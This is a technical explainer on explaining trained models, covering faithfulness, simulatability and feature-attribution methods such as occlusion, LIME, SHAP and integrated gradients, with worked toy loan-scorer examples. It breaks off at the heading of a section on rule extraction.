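# Explaining a trained model to other AI systems and to people: feature importance, rule extraction and tests of faithfulness

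## What it means to explain a trained model faithfully

A trained model, such as a credit scorer, image classifier or language model, is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules that a person wrote. A large model may hold billions of these numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about why it turned down a loan by reading them one by one. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for producing explanations. An explanation is any account of a model's behaviour given to a person or another program. It can be easy to read and still be wrong about the model, and much of the field's trouble comes from treating readable explanations as true.

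A trained model is a mathematical function, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues write as ŷ = f(x) in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022). Here x is a list of features (the recorded facts about one case) and ŷ is the model's output for that case.

Two toy loan scorers can show most of the difficulties. Each takes three facts about an applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (x1), low debt (x2) and a flag on the applicant's postcode (x3). A higher score favours the applicant.

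- f = 2·x1·x2 + x3
- g = x1 + x2 + x3

Scorer f adds two points when the applicant has steady income and low debt together, and nothing for having only one of them. Scorer g adds one point for each. Both add a point for the postcode flag. Three yes/no inputs allow eight different applicants:

| x1 (steady income) | x2 (low debt) | x3 (postcode flag) | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
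| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both scorers give 3 at (1,1,1), but at (1,0,1) f gives 1 and g gives 2. The difference g − f equals x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is 0 when x1 and x2 match and 1 when they don't. So if a lender's applicants always have both steady income and low debt, or neither, the lender can't tell from the scores which scorer it is using.

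People can't read a large neural network directly, as they can f and g, so most explanations of such networks are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training and the model does not use them to make its predictions. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 methods for language-processing models and distinguishes procedures that see only inputs and outputs ("black-box" access) from those that also read the values inside the model ("white-box" access). Language models add a further kind of explanation, since they can write out reasons for their own answers.

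A local explanation covers one prediction, such as an applicant's score of 1, and sometimes the predictions for similar inputs. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Explanations also differ in form. An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one prediction. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate the original's outputs. Other methods pick out representative examples from the data. Methods can disagree about the same prediction, which is one reason to define exactly what makes an explanation good.

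### Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Subhash and colleagues found that papers on explanation use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. There is a good case for distinguishing fidelity from faithfulness, because they are measured differently, although Subhash and colleagues treat them as a single property, as do Lyu and colleagues.

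Fidelity is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. Suppose g is a surrogate for f and agrees with it on four of the eight applicants. If all eight are equally likely, g's fidelity is 50%. If x1 and x2 are always equal among the lender's applicants, its fidelity is 100%. The surrogate is the same in both cases, so a fidelity score means very little without its distribution.

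Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to its receiver. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about natural language processing (NLP), is the standard source for this distinction. One of its examples is a text generator that is trained on explanations people wrote and then supplies a reason for each of a model's decisions. The reasons will tend to sound right because the generator learned to imitate people's reasons, but nothing connects them to how the model decided. Lyu and colleagues give a copy of all the model's weights as an explanation that is perfectly faithful but convinces no one. Their opposite extreme is a list of the features the receiver would have used, presented as the model's reasons, which is perfectly plausible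 but has nothing to do with the model.

People are easily satisfied by explanations, even empty ones. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 93% when they gave an empty one (they had to make copies) and 94% when they gave a real one (they were in a rush). The stakes in a photocopier queue are low, but a company could similarly attach an empty explanation to a decision to keep its users calm.

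Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a person will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences. Two of their rules for testing faithfulness follow from this. Testers should not ask people to rate explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testers also should not compare explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

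An explanation that looks wrong may still be faithful. Suppose a heat map, which colours each word by its attribution, shows a film-review classifier relying on "the" and "a" rather than on "awesome". The map may be unfaithful, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. In the second case, the map is useful because it reveals the problem.

Simulatability is how much an explanation improves a receiver's predictions of the model's outputs. The tester asks the receiver to predict outputs on new cases with and without the explanation, and takes the difference in score. A receiver who knows only that f gave 3 at (1,1,1) has to guess the output at (1,0,1). One who also knows that income and debt count only in combination, and that the postcode flag is worth one point, can work out that the answer is 1. The known flaw is label leakage, where the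 explanation raises the score by giving away the answer without showing how the model reached it. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the written explanation contains "not", the answer is very probably "contradiction", and a receiver can learn that cue and ignore the rest of the explanation.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to define, and Lyu and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating it as a yes/no property. They argue that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where it disagrees with the model. They would rather researchers report how faithful a method is, for which model and task, and in which region of the inputs. That seems right, but it requires a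 way to measure degrees of faithfulness, which they leave as an open problem.

### Three claims that an explanation may support

It helps to ask what somebody is entitled to conclude from an explanation. There are three possible claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. It gives the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs.
2. It predicts how the outputs respond to changes.
3. It describes the internal steps by which the model reaches its outputs.

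Suppose we again use g to explain f's score at (1,1,1). Both give 3, so g matches the model's output at that input. If the applicant then runs up debt and x2 drops to 0, g gives a score of 2 but f gives 1, so g fails to predict how the model responds to the change.

With only eight possible inputs, an explanation that gives f's output on every one also determines how the output responds to any change of input, because that response is the difference between two of those outputs. Real models have far more possible inputs than anyone can list, so evidence about their outputs comes from a sample, and predictions about changes can involve inputs outside that sample.

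Several recent papers define faithfulness in terms of predicting a model's responses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to help an observer predict the model's behaviour on inputs close to the original one, which is a form of simulatability. It tests this by comparing the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) bases its definition on interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal value, made to see how the output responds. The attribution scores must predict the observed effects of the interventions to within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered.

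The condition about training is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester blanks out an applicant's postcode and the score drops sharply. If the training data contained no blank postcodes, the drop may show only how the model handles blanks.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) divides tests of this general kind into three choices: how to produce the changed input, which response by the model to count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Tests that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to name the test used, much as a claim about fidelity needs to name a distribution.

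Describing the internal steps faithfully is harder still, because different steps can produce the same outputs. Suppose two programs both compute f. One multiplies x1 by x2, doubles the product and adds x3. The other stores the eight-row table and looks up the answer. They give the same output for every input, so no experiment on inputs can separate them, yet "it multiplies income by debt" is true of only the first. A tester who can change values inside the programs can tell them apart. At (1,1,1), forcing the product to 0 in the multiplying program lowers the score from 3 to 1, while the look-up program has no product to change.

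Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They describe this assumption without endorsing it. If it holds, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list but use quite different steps. The two programs for f support their view, because a method that gave both programs the same account of their steps would be wrong about at least one.

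*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal state in a sentence, then tests the sentence by reconstruction, roughly by checking whether it contains enough information to rebuild the state. One example in the paper is a sentence describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Successful reconstruction shows that the sentence identifies the right state. To find out whether that state causes the model to soften bad news, researchers have to alter the state and observe what the model writes.

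All three claims are about the model, not the world it predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that both predict a natural phenomenon perfectly, though only one has an inner structure that matches the phenomenon's. A scientist with either model and a faithful explanation of it would have the same evidence, but she would be right to read the explanation as a description of nature only if she had the matching model. For the lender, a perfect explanation of f is no evidence that income and debt matter to repayment only in combination.

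### What explanations are for

Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) list debugging, auditing, scientific insight and decision support as possible purposes, and argue that researchers should decide on the purpose before inventing another method. An applicant who wants a better score next year needs to know how the output responds to changes in the input. An investigator studying a self-driving car's crash may need the internal steps. A developer can benefit from a cruder explanation. Weller cites a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on its test images but may have relied on snow in the background. Knowing this is enough for a developer to distrust the classifier on a photo of a husky in snow.

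Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each a goal for 58.8% of them, and debugging for 52.9%, while only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. 23.5% said that they had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, leaving faithfulness unchecked is a problem for the two most common goals. An unfaithful explanation can still enhance trust, and someone who uses an explanation to understand patterns in the data needs it to be true of the model and the model to be true of the world.

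In their view, faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, an explanation might faithfully tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved someone ten years younger, but this is of no use to the applicant. They make an exception to the need for faithfulness when a user only wants to decide whether to rely on one particular output.

### Another AI system as the receiver

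Most of this literature is about explaining models to people. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) recounts how the British AI researcher Donald Michie established this focus in 1988. He called a learning system "strong" if it could communicate what it had learned in a form people understand, and "ultra-strong" if it could teach a person to perform better. He did not consider the reverse requirement, that a machine should receive messages it can understand.

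Weller did take machines seriously as receivers. Programs that work together would gain from being able to pass on general concepts that the recipient can apply to new tasks. He thought that communication between machines might be an easier place to start than communication with people, and that machines might come to share structures too complex for people to follow easily. His proposed measure of a good explanation is correspondingly simple. Agent A sends agent B a limited amount of information, and the score is B's improvement:

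score = (B's performance after the message) − (B's performance before it)

The measure may cover B's performance on one task or a range of tasks. Weller suggested a similar measure for people, and gave the chess advice "try to control the center" as an example of a message that helps a beginner. Measuring performance is appealing because nobody has to look inside B and decide whether it has understood.

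He attached two caveats. The first is bandwidth, the amount of information A may send, because without a limit A could send a complete copy of itself. A copy of the weights is useless to a human reader, but a program can run it, so the limit matters more when the receiver is a machine. The second is prior knowledge. Weller refers to A's, but B's must matter at least as much. If B starts with g as its model of f, the message that income and debt count only in combination corrects four of its eight answers about f, but if B already has f, the message adds nothing.

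What the score measures depends on B's task. If the task is to predict A's outputs, the improvement measures simulatability, which brings the problem of label leakage. Lyu and colleagues warn that leakage is harder to catch when the receiver is a model, since even a punctuation mark could serve as a cue that no person would notice. If the task is to predict something in the world, such as who will repay a loan, the score measures usefulness, and a useful message can be false about A. Suppose A computes f, but repayment actually follows g. If A sends B the formula for g as an account of its own scoring, B's forecasts improve even though the formula doesn't describe how A works.

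## Computing feature importance

An applicant with steady income, low debt and the postcode flag gets a score of 3 from f. A feature-importance method gives each of these three facts a number that shows how much it mattered to the score. Three numbers are quick to read and easy for one program to send to another. But there are many such methods, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction.

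Nearly all of these methods compare the model's output on the real input with its outputs on altered inputs, so the user has to decide how to represent an absent feature. The simplest option is a baseline, a fixed reference input that supplies the value of any absent feature. Most of the calculations below explain the difference between f's score at (1,1,1), which is 3, and its score at the baseline (0,0,0), which is 0.

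### Permutation importance and occlusion

Permutation importance measures how far a model's accuracy on a whole data set depends on one feature, so it is a global method. The user needs cases with known outcomes and follows four steps:

1. Measure the model's average error on the cases.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave the other features in place.
3. Measure the error again.
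4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

importance of feature j = (average error with feature j shuffled) − (original error)

The user chooses the data, the error measure and the number of shuffles. Suppose the data are the eight applicants, the measure is squared error, and the true outcomes equal f's scores, so the original error is 0. A shuffle changes an applicant's income value half the time, which moves the score by 2 points for the half of applicants with low debt. The importance of income is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 2² = 1. Debt also gets 1, and the postcode flag gets 0.5. For g, with outcomes equal to g's scores, every feature gets 0.5.

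Permutation importance measures the change in a model's error, so it can miss a feature that the model uses. If the true outcomes of the eight applicants depend only on income and debt, shuffling the flag doesn't change f's average error. The flag's importance is then 0, even though it adds a point to every flagged applicant's score.

Occlusion explains a single prediction. The user sets one feature to its baseline value, keeps the rest, and records the drop in the output:

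occlusion score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

At (1,1,1), removing income lowers f from 3 to 1, removing low debt does the same, and removing the flag lowers it from 3 to 2. The scores are therefore (2,2,1). They add up to 5, although f is only 3, because removing either income or low debt removes the whole two-point bonus, which is then counted twice. The scores are still correct as a measure of what the applicant would lose by changing one fact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, traces occlusion to image classifiers, where researchers slid a patch across the picture and recorded the change in the prediction at each position. For images, the user has to choose the size of the patch and what to fill it with.

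Occlusion underestimates the importance of features that can substitute for each other. If a model awards one point for steady income or low debt, and the applicant has both, then removing either one changes nothing. Both features get an importance score of 0, although removing them together would lose the point.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small surrogate around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The program makes altered copies of the input by switching features off, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies that stay closer to the original, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. The coefficients of the simple model are the attributions. In symbols, it chooses the surrogate h that minimises

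Σ w(z)·(f(z) − h(z))² + Ω(h)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, w(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps h short enough to read. The question behind the result is which simple formula best imitates the model near this input. The user must choose how to switch features off, how many copies to sample, how quickly the weights fall with distance and how heavy the penalty is.

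With equal weights on all eight applicants and no penalty, the best linear fit to f is

h = −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3

The R² of h is 0.75, so it accounts for three quarters of the variation in f's scores. But h is wrong by half a point for every applicant, too low when income and debt match and too high when they don't. Its fidelity is therefore 0%, compared with 50% for g, which has the same coefficients but not the −0.5. Yet h has the smaller average squared error, so two reasonable measures of a surrogate can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

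The choice of weights matters as much. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients for f become (4/3, 4/3, 1). If the weights fall off so fast that only copies with a single feature missing count, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores, (2, 2, 1). How local the explanation is therefore depends on a setting, and changing that setting can move the attribution of income from 1 to 2. When a model has many features, attributions may also vary between runs, because the program can try only a sample of the possible copies and each run may draw a different sample.

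### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a model, the features are the members and the output is the earnings. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their real values one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in output when it arrives. Then do this for every possible order and take the average. With three features there are six orders:

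| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Income and low debt earn two points only when both are present, so whichever is added second is credited with both points. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each averages one point. The Shapley values for f are therefore (1,1,1).

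The general formula groups together the orders that give the same credit. Let d be the number of features, S a set of features that have already arrived, |S| the size of that set, and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S have their real values:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

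Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets 0, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) treats this proof as strong theoretical support for the method. But the proof takes v as given, so it doesn't help us decide how to represent an absent feature.

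SHAP, a method and software tool that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, fills in absent features from background data, usually drawn from the training set, and defines v(S) as the average output over those fillings. The resulting values measure how far each feature moves this applicant's score from the average score. If the background is the eight applicants, f's average is 1, so there are 2 points to explain, and the values at (1,1,1) are (0.75, 0.75, 0.5). The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the comparison is now with an average applicant instead of one who has nothing.

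Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every set of features, 8 sets for three features and more than a million for twenty, so programs use shortcuts. KernelSHAP is a version of the LIME regression with special weights. It gives infinite weight to the original input and to the copy with everything switched off, so the fit must match the model exactly at both. For f at (1,1,1) with the all-zero baseline, the regression returns x1 + x2 + x3, which is g. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

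Deng and colleagues express both occlusion and Shapley values with one formula, a weighted average of the changes in output when a feature is added to different sets of other features. Occlusion puts all of the weight on the set that contains every other feature, while Shapley values spread it over all of the sets.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network's outputs usually vary smoothly with its inputs, so a program can compute the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. This takes little computation, but the gradient can understate a feature's importance where the output has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the one-input model 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the gradient there makes the input look almost irrelevant.

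Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [slope of f in direction i at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

For f, the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) consists of the points (α,α,α). The slope in the direction of income is 2·x2, which equals 2α on this line and averages 1. Low debt also gets 1 by the same calculation, and the flag's slope is always 1, so the result is again (1,1,1). The scores always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

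The user must choose the baseline and the path. If the baseline is (1,0,0), representing an applicant who already has steady income, f's scores become (0,2,1), because income no longer differs from the baseline and low debt completes the pair by itself. An all-black baseline is common for image models but often a poor choice, because black pixels may be part of what the model recognises. A blurred copy of the image is one alternative. Sarpong and Commey report that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

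Unlike the other methods, integrated gradients depends on the model's outputs for inputs between the real ones, such as half a steady income. The formula 2·x1²·x2 + x3 gives all eight applicants the same scores as f. Its Shapley values at (1,1,1) are also (1,1,1), but its integrated gradients are (4/3, 2/3, 1). Integrated gradients can't be computed for a program that looks up f's scores in an eight-row table, because the program has no slopes.

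### Two scorers with the same scores

In g, each feature adds one point no matter what arrived before it, and every slope is 1. Its Shapley values and integrated gradients at (1,1,1) are therefore (1,1,1), identical to f's. The comparison across methods looks like this:

| Method, at (1,1,1) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline (0,0,0) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Linear fit, equal weights | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
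| Linear fit, weight halved per missing feature | (4/3, 4/3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0,0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0,0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Shapley values, eight applicants as background | (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

A person or program that receives only the scores (1,1,1) cannot tell which scorer produced them, and so cannot work out how many points the applicant would lose by running up debt. The scores correctly divide up the 3 points, but they don't predict how the output responds to a change. Putting them into a sentence for a language model adds no information.

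Background data separates f from g in the last row, but f still gets the same importance values as a different scorer, 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + x3 − 1. Both give 3 at (1,1,1) and average 1 over the eight applicants, and both get importance values of (0.75, 0.75, 0.5). But for an applicant who loses steady income, this scorer gives 1.5 and f gives 1.

Scoring pairs of features as well partly solves the problem. The Shapley–Taylor index, an extension of Shapley values, gives f a score of 0 for income alone, 0 for low debt alone, 1 for the flag and 2 for income and low debt as a pair. For g, it gives 1 to each feature and 0 to every pair. Scoring pairs makes the explanation longer, since a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and interactions can involve more than two features.

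### Correlated features

Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have both steady income and low debt, the other half have neither, and the postcode flag is independent of both. Shuffling income, occluding it or filling it in from background data creates applicants with one and not the other, whom the lender never sees. The alternative is to fill in absent features only with values that actually occur alongside the ones that remain. For Shapley values, the two options correspond to two definitions of v(S):

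- Breaking the correlation: average f over background values of the absent features, whatever the values of the features in S. The technical name is interventional.
- Keeping the correlation: average f only over cases that match the input on the features in S. The technical name is conditional.

People often describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. A third scorer, k = 2·x1 + x3, which doesn't use debt, shows why. At (1,1,1), breaking the correlation gives importance scores of (1, 0, 0.5), and the 0 for debt is true to the model. Keeping the correlation gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Debt now shares the credit with income, which is true to the data because, among this lender's applicants, knowing someone's debt tells you exactly as much about their score as knowing their income.

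On these applicants, k gives the same scores as f and g. Keeping the correlation must therefore give all three the same attributions, because it uses only outputs for cases that occur. Breaking the correlation gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both f and g, which distinguishes k from them but doesn't distinguish them from each other.

Researchers disagree about whether to break or keep the correlation between features by default. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking it (the interventional version) for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer keeping it (the conditional version) in risk management, because breaking it means evaluating the model at points that never occur in the data. The two versions can give values that differ by an arbitrarily large factor when features are perfectly correlated. Sarpong and Commey suggest using the interventional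 version by default for tabular data, and discussing the conditional version when the correlation has a structural cause, such as one column being calculated from another.

Breaking the correlation is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, because an attribution that credits an unused feature would mislead the auditor. But the model's outputs on impossible applicants may be arbitrary, and someone can exploit them. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so that the explanations hide the discrimination. Keeping the correlation prevents this, but it usually requires a second model to estimate which values go together, and someone has to check that model as well.

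### Do conflicting scores discredit the methods?

Practitioners who run several methods on one prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's group compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order. Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem with one photograph of a bird, for which nine popular methods produce visibly different heat maps. Assuming that only one attribution can be truly faithful, they conclude that some of the methods must be unfaithful.

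Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption, arguing that every attribution method defines importance through its own choices, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The toy scorer supports their view, since occlusion gives (2,2,1) for f, Shapley values give (1,1,1), and both calculations are correct. When two methods conflict, Sarpong and Commey propose checking first that both explain the same output and use the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat absent features alike, and finally that neither result is off because of too few samples. They count a conflict as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

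This is a good answer to the charge that conflicting scores prove somebody made an error, but it helps less when a person receives only one set of scores. The postcode flag gets a fifth of the total credit for f under occlusion and a third under Shapley values, so a lender who wants to play down its use of postcodes can report the occlusion scores, and the calculation will still be correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also finds no consensus on what a correct attribution is. It proposes to assign attributions first to very simple functions, which output 1 in one region of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, and then to add these up to get the attributions for larger models. People may find it easier to agree on attributions for the simple functions, but they still have to choose them.

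### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A more damaging objection is that some popular methods can fail at the job people give them even when everyone agrees on the settings. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
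- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The user sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two possible behaviours near it, for example whether raising a feature raises the output or lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in each of the two cases, taken for the worst model that fits the case. The main theorem says that, for any rule that relies on the scores alone,

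specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality with 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

Two models with a single input x show why. The baseline is x = 0 and the input being explained is x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each model. But raising the input slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. The general proof also relies on the fact that changing the model's behavior further from the input can produce any score, whatever the model does near the input.

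The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the input, and some of the baseline must fall outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. This excludes the yes/no features of f and g, though their identical scores are a problem of the same kind. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

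Bilodeau and colleagues examined how common such failures are in two ways. For a family of very simple curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and explained 20 test examples per network. They used the explanations to judge which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as random guessing.

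Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A Shapley value near zero doesn't support that conclusion without further assumptions.

Even with these theorems, someone who knows that a model is linear can read its coefficients from the scores, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Knowledge about the data or the training procedure may also narrow down the possible models enough for the scores to be informative, although the experiments give little reason to count on it. The theorems don't apply to running the model on changed inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has settled on a question. This can take little computation for a single feature. To establish the right answers in their experiments, they needed only 20 altered copies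 of an example per feature. The theorems concern what a user can infer from one method's scores, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they say that the theorems make disagreement among methods mathematically unavoidable.

SHAP divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features, as it was designed to. But people who see a positive score for income generally want to know whether more income would help, and they can't learn that from the score alone.

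### The logic-based critique of SHAP

Since 2023 Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors have argued that SHAP's definition is at fault, however accurately a program computes it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, summarise the case with small models such as this one:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
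| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1) the output is 1, and x1 = 1 guarantees it regardless of x2. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Here x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely as background, the SHAP scores come out the other way round:

- The average output is 0.75. Fixing x1 first raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. Fixing x2 first raises the average to 1.25, and fixing x1 afterwards brings it down to 1, a change of −0.25. The score of x1 is the average of the two changes, 0.
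- Fixing x2 first changes the average by +0.5, and fixing it after x1 changes nothing. The score of x2 is 0.25.

They report similar cases for classifiers and for continuous models, including ones whose output can change only at a limited rate. To correct the scores, they keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 if it doesn't. In the example, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. The program nuSHAP estimates these corrected scores.

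A defender of SHAP can reply that its 0 is a correct average of two effects that cancel. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it breaks their rule that a feature should get 0 if and only if it is irrelevant, and somebody who wants an average contribution need not accept that rule. But many people take a score of 0 to mean that the feature doesn't matter, and the critique succeeds against that reading, because changing x1 alone from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5. Létoffé and colleagues also quote SHAP's users defending the tool on the grounds that it has contributed to important discoveries and that its paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, but neither point addresses the problem.

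The corrected scores cannot separate f from g either. Both functions output 3 only at (1,1,1), so all three features are needed to guarantee that output, and each gets 1/3. If outputs within one point count as equivalent, f gets (1/2, 1/2, 0) and g gets (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the user must also choose the tolerance. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it can miss exceptions outside the sample.

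Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits. They scored how far the tools' rankings agreed on the top features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They report "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed, with average overlap ranging from 0.0 for the digits to 0.84 for a small data set about iris flowers. Low overlap shows only that the tools measure different things, so favouring one over the other still requires the argument about relevance.

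### Reporting the choices

Deng and colleagues regard the faithfulness of attributions as unresolved. They sort the methods into seven families and give three reasons for the impasse: the methods are hard to compare, most of them lack a solid theoretical basis, and nobody has a set of true attributions to test them against. They look to mathematical proofs about the methods for progress. Sarpong and Commey put more weight on disclosure, and offer a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

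1. The model and the exact output being explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display.
3. The baseline or reference data.
4. How the method fills in or alters absent features.
5. The path, orders of arrival or sampling design.
6. Which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the estimated error.
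8. Whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known failures that could affect this case.

The checklist is a proposal with no official standing. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with an imagined credit model of 14 features. The model's report lists the tree-based method, the 1,000 reference cases, the decision to break correlations, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. Readers of such a report can see what the scores measure and where to be careful, which they can't learn from a heat map or ranking alone.

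Item 9 is the hardest to satisfy. A common way to measure faithfulness is to delete the features with the highest scores and record how far the output falls. But Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that part of the fall may occur because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

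## Extracting rules from a trained model

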